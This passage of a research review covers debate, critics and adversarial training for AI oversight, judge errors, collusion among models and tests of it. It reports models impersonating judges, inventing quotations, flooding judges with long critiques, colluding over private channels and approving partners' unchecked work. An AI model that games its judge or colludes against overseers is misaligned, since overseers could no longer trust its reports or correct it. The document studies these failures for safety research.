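3. A weaker model that does not learn, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results. They compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone, and with training directly on the correct answers:

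| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. This stability is useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

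The difference in peak accuracy is less certain. It is based on three runs with the judge alone and four debate runs with different settings. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate confidence, because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent.

Bob's behaviour fits the incentives in the made-up example. The instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified steps Alice had not justified, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues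 think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

They also tried a judge that could not reason before its verdict. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed many of his claims. When Alice could write a rebuttal, accuracy recovered to almost that of the normal judge without a rebuttal.

Another of their experiments separates finding the truth from convincing the judge of it. They trained only Bob, using the correct answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions when the reward depended on his own verdict, but made slow progress when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. Bob's knowledge is of little use to the overseer if the judge doesn't respond to it.

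Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics problems, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The last row of the example shows this situation.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics without any training. The critic could agree with the proposer, so it did not have to attack correct answers. The researchers measured how well a weaker judge separated correct from incorrect solutions to programming and logic problems, using an F1 score that weights both classes equally. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mostly because the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no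 significant difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judges checked less on their own once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest measuring both the critic's advantage over the judge and how much the judge checks before using debate to train a model.

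It is less clear whether the critic needs training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain.

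In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ because a proposer in a long training run can learn to evade a fixed critic, whereas selection only chooses among solutions the proposer already writes. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, which may have been too few to detect a small benefit.

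Human judges also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

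Results for model judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Could the opponents collude?

Rival shops can both gain from collusion because their customers pay the higher prices. Debaters who earn $r$ and $1-r$ have no third party to supply extra reward, so a debater who overlooks an opponent's error loses exactly what the opponent gains. Repeated play doesn't change this. The two rewards add up to one in every debate, so trading favours can't raise both debaters' averages.

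This argument covers only the training reward. Models might also share an aim from another source, such as earlier training. Suppose each debater values keeping a certain flaw hidden at $k$, and Bob would gain 0.5 in reward by exposing it. If Bob cares only about the current debate, he stays silent when $k$ is above 0.5. If both debaters care about later debates, with a discount factor of 0.9, and stop covering for each other after one exposure, Bob can do better by staying silent even at $k = 0.1$, because silence is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, compared with a single gain of 0.5. Training that credits each debate separately gives no incentive for such a long-term arrangement, but a model could still form one.

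The experiments by Kenton and colleagues offer some evidence that training on the reward can override other aims. When Alice was instructed to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. With the weakened judge, however, a Bob instructed to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. Kenton and colleagues also point out that instructions are easier to override than goals a model has learned.

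Drexler (2019) argues more broadly that people can prevent collusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes organizing advanced AI as many specialized services instead of a single agent, and the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument about collusion. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly, especially if it can survive a few defectors. A designer can make collusion harder by using many different systems with opposed tasks, limiting their communication, and giving fixed models separate problems with no memory of earlier ones. Any one of several critics could then expose a deception, so people could use the systems' answers without trusting each system.

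Critics object that very capable systems might all do better by cooperating against their human overseers. Such systems might predict one another's choices without exchanging messages and find strategies that the designers had not considered. Giving the systems exactly opposite goals would remove their common interest, but the critics doubt that current training methods can instil goals so precisely. Supporters of the proposal reply that general claims about intelligent agents do not rule out every specific design.

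An intermediate view is that Drexler's conditions could work for a large and varied group but not for two unconstrained debaters. Self-play debate has several features that he says make collusion easier: it has only two players, and they share weights and interact repeatedly. But their training rewards are exactly opposed, and a single honest critic can end collusion that depends on silence. As with attackers and defenders, sharing weights does not by itself reward collusion. None of these debate experiments tested whether capable models with a hidden common goal would cover for each other.

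### Mistakes in common

Models can also miss the same error without colluding. Suppose a proposer gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions, and the critic and the judge each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 10% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of answers are wrong and undetected. If they always miss the same wrong answers, the figure is 2%, five times as high, although neither is less accurate.

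Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a rate of 60% on some benchmarks for a set of over 350 models. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, the rate expected by chance would be 33%. The overlap is larger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It is also larger between more accurate models, so replacing a judge with a more accurate one may not make the judging more independent.

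Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ their average correlation. For ten judges this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

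Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Similar training could explain this, but so could unclear criteria or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference grades.

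Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved the accuracy of language model panels. When identical models deliberated, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, which suggests that diversity can help deliberation even if it doesn't measurably improve the panel's accuracy.

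A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong model judges agreed with people over 80% of the time but tended to prefer longer answers and their own answers. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as a failure to carry out an assigned role because of interaction with other agents. Under this definition, a judge that favours a similar model is colluding, even without an agreement between them. Paraphrasing the text reduces the superficial part of this preference, but the rest can be hard to eliminate.

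In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge's preference for that model's style should mostly cancel out, because both debaters benefit from it. But if the judge and the debaters all believe the same false claim, whichever copy defends the truth is at a disadvantage.

### Separate rewards and pairwise judgments

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvGame, a game in which the attacker and defender are separate models, as in *MAGIC*. Their rewards are not exact opposites.

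AdvGame's judge compares pairs of replies. For a harmful request, the defender wins with the better *deflection*, a reply that gives safe information on a related subject. The attacker wins if its prompt leads to the reply that complies more fully with the original request. For harmless requests, the defender is judged on compliance and the attacker on deflection, and a further check rejects prompts that change the request's meaning.

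Paulus and colleagues chose these rewards because a simple sign flip would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. The difference for a harmful request is:

| Defender's reply | Favoured by opposite rewards | Favoured by AdvGame's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | Defender | Defender |
| Openly harmful answer | Attacker | Attacker |
| Gibberish | Attacker | Neither |
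| Harmful answer that the judge takes for a deflection | Defender | Possibly both |

The last row is an inference from the reward rules. If the judge fails to detect the harm when checking for deflection but detects the compliance when checking for compliance, both players benefit from the same bad reply. This could not happen if their rewards were opposite. AdvGame's different criteria come from giving a single language model different instructions, so they may share that model's blind spots.

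In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the rates of harmful answers to disguised harmful requests were:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical rewards | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply separately and the higher score wins | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, judge compares replies directly | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

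The last two rows differ only in how the judge forms its preferences, so they are good evidence in favor of direct comparison in this setting. The version with separate scores had looked better during training, when its own judge measured its progress. The evidence that separating the players helps is weaker, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also differ in their rewards and training data. AdvGame's Llama model also became safer but less helpful, answering only 69.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

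Kenton and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics: a single player learned to exploit pairwise judgments faster than judgments of one solution at a time. A simple model shows how both results are possible. Suppose the judge's impression of a reply is its quality $q$ plus an error $b$. Comparing two replies gives

$$(q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

Pairwise judging cancels any error the judge makes equally on both replies, such as a general tendency to score too high or too low. If only one reply contains a trick that fools the judge, the error remains and the comparison favors that reply. Pairwise judging can therefore still select for features that raise the judge's score without improving quality.

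### Rewarding cooperation

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, which trains a conversation agent to answer requests and a feedback agent to suggest improvements, rather than training the two as opponents. Both agents remain in use after training, so an attacker has to get past both.

The conversation agent earns 1 if the judge finds its reply neither unsafe nor needlessly cautious, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent labels the reply and, if it sees a problem, sends advice. Its reward is

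$$\alpha\,(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})\,L + \lambda L + \gamma F$$

where $R_{\text{before}}$ and $R_{\text{after}}$ are the conversation agent's rewards before and after the advice. $L$ is 1 if the feedback agent's label matches the judge's and 0 if not, $F$ rewards the correct format, and the Greek letters are weights. The feedback agent thus benefits when its partner improves.

With Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation agent alone with the same reward lowered these rates to 13.2% and 11.9%. Cooperation therefore reduced both further, especially harmful answers, though some of the benefit comes from having a second model check each reply.

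The reward still depends on the judge, even for the 20 harmful replies it passes as safe. If the feedback agent correctly labels one of these replies unsafe, $L$ is 0 and the agent earns only the format reward, even if its advice leads to a safe reply. If it approves the harmful reply, $L$ is 1 and it earns an extra $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in the second stage of training, which removes the bonus for approving the reply but still leaves no reward for reporting it. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted labels to find mistakes that judges share. If some of the rewards came from such labels, the feedback agent could earn more by reporting some of these replies than by approving them.

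## How can one test whom a critic serves?

A team that trains opponents can check at several points whose interests the training serves. The tests below start with reading the code, which takes minutes, and end with human audits of the finished system.

### Read the training target

The first step is to find the critic's training target, the number it learns to match. This means checking whose reward enters the target, whose critic estimates the later rewards, and whether the program flips a sign, adds rewards together or averages parameters between agents. Adding rewards together is worrying if the agents are supposed to compete, and so is flipping a sign if bonuses or penalties stop their rewards from summing to zero.

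It is worth following the number all the way to the policy update, because a later step can remove part of it. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train language models on an objective called SEPO, which subtracts three penalties from a player's payoff $u$:

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

Here $e$ is what hostile opponents gain, $c$ is the player's tendency to join in harmful coordination, $x$ is the harm to others, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The printed algorithm calculates one total penalty for all the games against a given training opponent, then subtracts the average reward across those games in each round. Since every game gets the same penalty, the subtraction cancels it, and the penalty has no effect on the update. For example, suppose two games have payoffs of 3 and 1 and the penalty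 is 2. The rewards are 1 and −1 with the penalty, averaging 0, and 3 and 1 without it, averaging 2. In both cases, the advantages before scaling are +1 and −1.

Arumugam and colleagues know that a constant penalty cancels like this, and say they avoid the problem by calculating the exploit penalty separately for each game and normalizing each round separately. But the printed algorithm uses a single penalty, and normalizing by round does not help when every game in the round has the same penalty. Their comparison of the two kinds of normalization doesn't show whether they avoided the problem, because the ranges of the exploit scores overlap (0.33 ± 0.02 and 0.312 ± 0.011). The code they ran may differ from the printed algorithm, so it is worth checking.

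Reading the target can't show how well the network has learned it, or whether the reward reflects what the developer wants.

### Compare the critic with each party's returns

The next test treats the critic as a black box. The team records its output in many situations, along with the returns that each party went on to collect, and fits

$$\text{critic's output} \approx c_0 + c_1 G_1 + c_2 G_2$$

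where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two parties' returns. A critic for the first party should have $c_1$ near 1 and $c_2$ near 0. A critic for the joint reward should have both near 1.

Take a single night in the museum with the scuffle, and two critics that see both players' choices:

| Thief enters, guard watches | Thief's return | Guard's return | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
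| A, A | −2 | −2 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| A, B | 3 | −3 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| B, A | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| B, B | −2 | −2 | −1.9 | −3.9 |

A least-squares fit gives coefficients of 1.0 and 0.1 for the first critic, so it serves the thief. For the second critic, the coefficients are about 1.0 and 0.9, so it predicts the joint reward, regardless of its name in the code. Many programs rescale returns before training, and then the ratio of the coefficients matters more than their size.

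Without the scuffle, the regression can determine only the difference $c_1 - c_2$. The guard's return in the original museum game is always minus the thief's, so coefficients of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and −1. A critic for the sum would still be recognizable, because its output would always be close to zero.

Luck also distorts the result. If half the variation in a party's returns comes from chance events that the critic can't foresee, a coefficient that should be 1 shrinks to about 0.5. When the same luck affects both parties, some of the weight can move from one coefficient to the other. The team can reduce this problem by replaying each situation many times with the current policies and using the average returns.

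### Change what the opponent hides

One can test for leaks of private information by freezing a policy and replaying recorded games, changing only the hidden information. In poker, this means swapping the opponent's face-down cards but keeping the visible cards and bets the same. For a language model that defends against attacks, it means replacing the attacker's hidden reasoning but keeping the request. The policy's action probabilities should not change at all. If they do, the hidden information is reaching the policy, perhaps through network layers it shares with the critic.

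A policy can pass this check and still have a secret stored in its weights, like the coin guesser that kept learning while the coin stayed under the cup. To detect this, the team would count how often the guesser is right. In 1,000 games, blind guessing should succeed about 500 times, give or take 16, while that guesser would succeed about 620 times. In games like poker, this comparison has to use cases with the same visible history, because a player may legitimately infer weak cards from timid bets.

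If a secret, such as an encryption key, stays the same throughout training, the team needs to test with a new one. A drop in performance shows that the policy had adapted to the old secret, though not necessarily because of the critic. Training a second policy with a local critic would help show whether the original critic was the cause.

The regression test and the secret-swapping test are proposals based on how critics work. None of the studies cited here reports either test, on small games or on language models. The closest result is from Lyu and colleagues' Guess Game, where an average reward above 5 would have revealed a leak.

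### Measure the two roles' gradients

If two roles share weights, the team can calculate each role's gradient separately, before adding them together or limiting their size. In the earlier notation, $d$ is the defender's gradient and $a$ is the attacker's, and each role's progress against a frozen opponent falls by $d\cdot a$.

The lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle between them. Suppose $d$ has length 10, $a$ has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. Then $d\cdot a$ is 2, so the defender loses only 2 of its gain of 100. The attacker also loses 2, but it would have gained only 1 by itself, so it gets worse by 1. A mild conflict can therefore reverse the learning of the role with the smaller gradient. An attacker's gradient near zero is another warning sign, since it may mean that all its attempts earn the same reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the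 advantages to zero in such cases.

Noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero. To estimate how much, a team can split each role's conversations into two halves, calculate a gradient from each half, and measure the cosine between the two gradients, which would be 1 without noise. Suppose it is 0.08 for both roles, and the cosine between the two roles' updates, using halves of the same size, is −0.02. Dividing −0.02 by 0.08 gives a corrected cosine of −0.25. This is a substantial conflict, because a negative cosine means that the updates work against each other. The correction works only if the two roles' gradients come from different conversations, so that their noise is unrelated.

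Gradients describe one small step, so they can't show how much harm builds up over a whole run. They also don't identify the critic's target, because roles with entirely separate rewards can still interfere with each other.

### Play against frozen outsiders

The remaining tests examine behaviour. In *cross-play*, the team freezes each role and plays it against opponents from other training runs. To compare two attackers, it tests both against the same defenders, and it compares defenders in the same way. A role that does well only against the opponent it trained with is worrying. Among rival shops, a sharp fall in profits against new opponents suggests that the original pair had learned to coordinate.

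Cross-play is practical for language models. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues used it to show that attackers with separate adapters were stronger than those that shared weights with the defender.

A good result against outsiders can still hide serious weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on Leduc poker, a small version of the game. It lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player, about 30% of what the best possible opponent would have won. The policy was slightly easier to exploit than one that played at random, but the near-equilibrium player was not designed to exploit weaknesses. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

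### Train an opponent to find weaknesses

The more demanding test is to freeze one side and train a new opponent solely to beat it. *Exploitability* measures how much such an opponent could gain. Timbers and colleagues define a related number, NashConv, for a pair of policies in a two-player zero-sum game. It adds up what each player would earn by switching to its best reply while the other's policy stays fixed:

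$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = v_1(b_1, \pi_2) + v_2(\pi_1, b_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the best replies. Exploitability is half of this. When both museum players toss coins, the thief's best reply is to enter A, which earns 1.5. The guard's best reply is to watch A, which costs it 0.5. NashConv is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and exploitability is 0.5. In equilibrium both are zero.

A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on NashConv, because it may not have found the best reply. If the thief's trainee learned to always enter B, it would earn 0.5. The estimated NashConv would then be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the coin-tossers would appear to be in equilibrium.

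In Leduc poker, where the true NashConv is known to be 4.78, the opponents trained by Timbers and colleagues found 4.46. They did worse in a larger poker game against a policy that always calls, finding 1.61 of 2.33, while a simple poker rule of thumb found 2.31.

The chess results of Timbers and colleagues are a better warning. Their trained opponent beat an AlphaZero-style program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. They think it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, their opponent exploited the computer scoring rules and beat its target however much the target searched. The attack on KataGo avoided the problem of never winning by starting with weak versions of the program.

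Failure to find a weakness is therefore informative only if we also know how much effort went into the search. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialized processors for a day. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate opponent for each seat in Liar's Poker, and these opponents gained less as the target trained for longer. This could mean that the target had fewer weaknesses, that they were harder to find, or both.

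### Exploitability in language models

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured the exploitability of six current language models in a game where one player wins more when the two players' choices match and the other wins more when they differ, so both have to be unpredictable. For each version of the prompt, Foster used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to score it. Choosing and scoring an action on the same replies would make even a perfectly random player look exploitable.

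The opponent earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could call a random number generator, this gain ranged from −1.5% to 14%, and for two models it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the other models often did not use the generator.

Much of this would not have shown up in overall frequencies. In one version of the game, Gemma 4 31B picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could predict every choice. It still chose each action exactly half the time, as it should in equilibrium. Foster's opponent picks one fixed action per prompt in a one-shot game, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

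Arumugam and colleagues use a cheaper measure. They play the model against a small fixed set of hostile strategies and average what these gain. The scores below are for the untrained model, after it imitated expert play, and after SEPO training:

| Game | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.703 / 0.828 / 0.703 | 5.000 / 3.125 / 1.250 |
| Auction | 0.146 / 0.000 / 0.021 | 0.042 / 0.250 / 0.125 |
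| Negotiation over one sum | 0.000 / 3.000 / 2.000 | 1.500 / 2.000 / 0.000 |
| Negotiation with private values | 0.063 / 6.031 / 0.141 | 0.781 / 1.719 / 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.211 / 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.705 / 0.347 / 0.000 |

The final score is lower than the untrained model's in five cases, higher in four and unchanged in one. The results also depend on when training stops. Qwen scored zero in Kuhn poker at step 75 but rose to 0.847 by the end. For Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's text gives 0.625 at every stage, which doesn't match the figures in its main results.

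The paper also defines the score inconsistently. Its formula subtracts a "fair" payoff from the hostile player's payoff, so the score can't exceed 5 − 3 = 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Elsewhere, the paper describes the score as how much more the hostile player earns than the model, which fits Qwen's 5.000.

A model can score zero without being in equilibrium, because the test set may leave out strategies that would exploit it. The hostile set for Kuhn poker contains only two strategies, one near equilibrium and one that always bets. In the museum, a guard who always watches A would score zero if the test set contained only a thief who always enters A, but the guard would lose a coin every night to a thief who enters B.

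### Measure collusion

Exploitability cannot detect a cartel, because two firms that keep prices high may be hard to exploit. SEPO has a separate term for collusion, which measures how the model behaves with a partner that invites it, such as a bidder who always bids low. The paper reports this term only as part of a combined safety score, and that score doesn't follow from the printed formula. In Kuhn poker the weights for collusion and outside costs are zero, so a model with a payoff of 0 and an exploit score of 0 should have a safety score of 0, but the paper gives −0.931.

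*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes auditing a pricing algorithm's sales data for *regret*, the extra profit that the seller passed up. A simple version compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. A stricter version, *calibrated regret*, groups the rounds by the price the seller charged and checks whether another price would have earned more in each group.

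A firm can pass the simple test and fail the stricter one. In the earlier two-firm market, suppose the rival alternates between prices of 130 and 50, and the first firm responds with 110 and 70. It earns 5,200 on average. The best single price, 82, would have earned 5,184, so the firm passes the simple test. But in the rounds when it charged 110, a price of 94 would have earned 256 more, so it fails the stricter test. Hartline and colleagues prove that a seller can manipulate many algorithms that pass only the simple test into keeping prices above the competitive level, which benefits both sellers.

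A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. Charging 130 against a rival's 130 is the best reply for a firm whose costs are 82 instead of 10. Hartline and colleagues found that simulated Q-learning sellers with high prices passed when the auditor allowed too wide a range of costs. The original test, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), also required sellers to charge every possible price occasionally. The newer version assumes the worst about prices that a seller never charged. Both audits concern pricing algorithms. High regret can also mean that an algorithm performs poorly.

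*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to language models that are supposed to work as a team. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside. A separate judge reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

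They gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the judge's rating rose by a point or more in only two. When the instructions told the pair to maximize their own joint reward, each measure flagged 15 models. The rise in 11 models is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because any increase above zero counted, and chance would produce an increase in about half the models. The disagreement between the measures is still a reason to examine both messages and actions. The method requires the auditor to know which agents might be in the coalition.

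Another approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tests this on committees of four agents, some of which are instructed to steer a vote. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) finds that probes scored high on its benchmark mostly by recognizing which agents had received the instructions. A fairer test compares agents that colluded with agents that received the same instructions and refused.

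Changing the conditions can show what sustains collusion once it has formed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of language models that check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after seeing its partner's full log, but the logs were too long to send. An episode counted as collusive if both approved anyway. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and resumed them under new conditions:

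| Change | Result for the three models |
|---|---|
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | Both approve in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes |
| Reward stops, and a fresh agent replaces one partner | The old partner approves in 73%, 99% and 56% of cases; the newcomer never does |
| Reward stops, and both lose their memory | No collusion |
| Full logs fit, and one partner's work is faulty | The other approves it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases |

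Removing only the reward, or replacing only one agent, would have left much of the behaviour in place. The last row suggests that the agents were partly working around an impossible rule, which is milder than conspiring against the overseer. These agents were partners from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how debaters with opposite rewards would behave.

### Check the judge

When a judge supplies the reward, a critic can pass the regression test and still predict nothing but the judge's mistakes. Three additions help.

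The team should include harmless requests, some worded like attacks, and count refusals separately. A defender that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect in cross-play and be impossible to exploit.

The test should also score the results with a judge that played no part in training, as La Malfa and colleagues did in their cross-play. If the two judges' scores move further apart during training, that is a sign that the players are exploiting the training judge. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that they are not, because language models share many errors. Paulus and colleagues also tested their defenders against attack methods from outside the training run.

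People should then audit a random sample of the cases where both players and the judge agree, because a mistake that all three share would not cause a dispute. If the auditors check 300 of these cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 100 errors in 10,000 cases. The auditors should reach their own verdict before they read the players' arguments, which may have been selected for persuasiveness.

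With these labels, the team can repeat the regression using the judge's verdict and the auditors' verdict in place of the two parties' returns. In the earlier example, the judge passed 20 of 100 harmful replies as safe. If a critic has learned to predict the judge and values those 20 as highly as truly safe replies, its coefficient on the auditors' verdict will be near zero.
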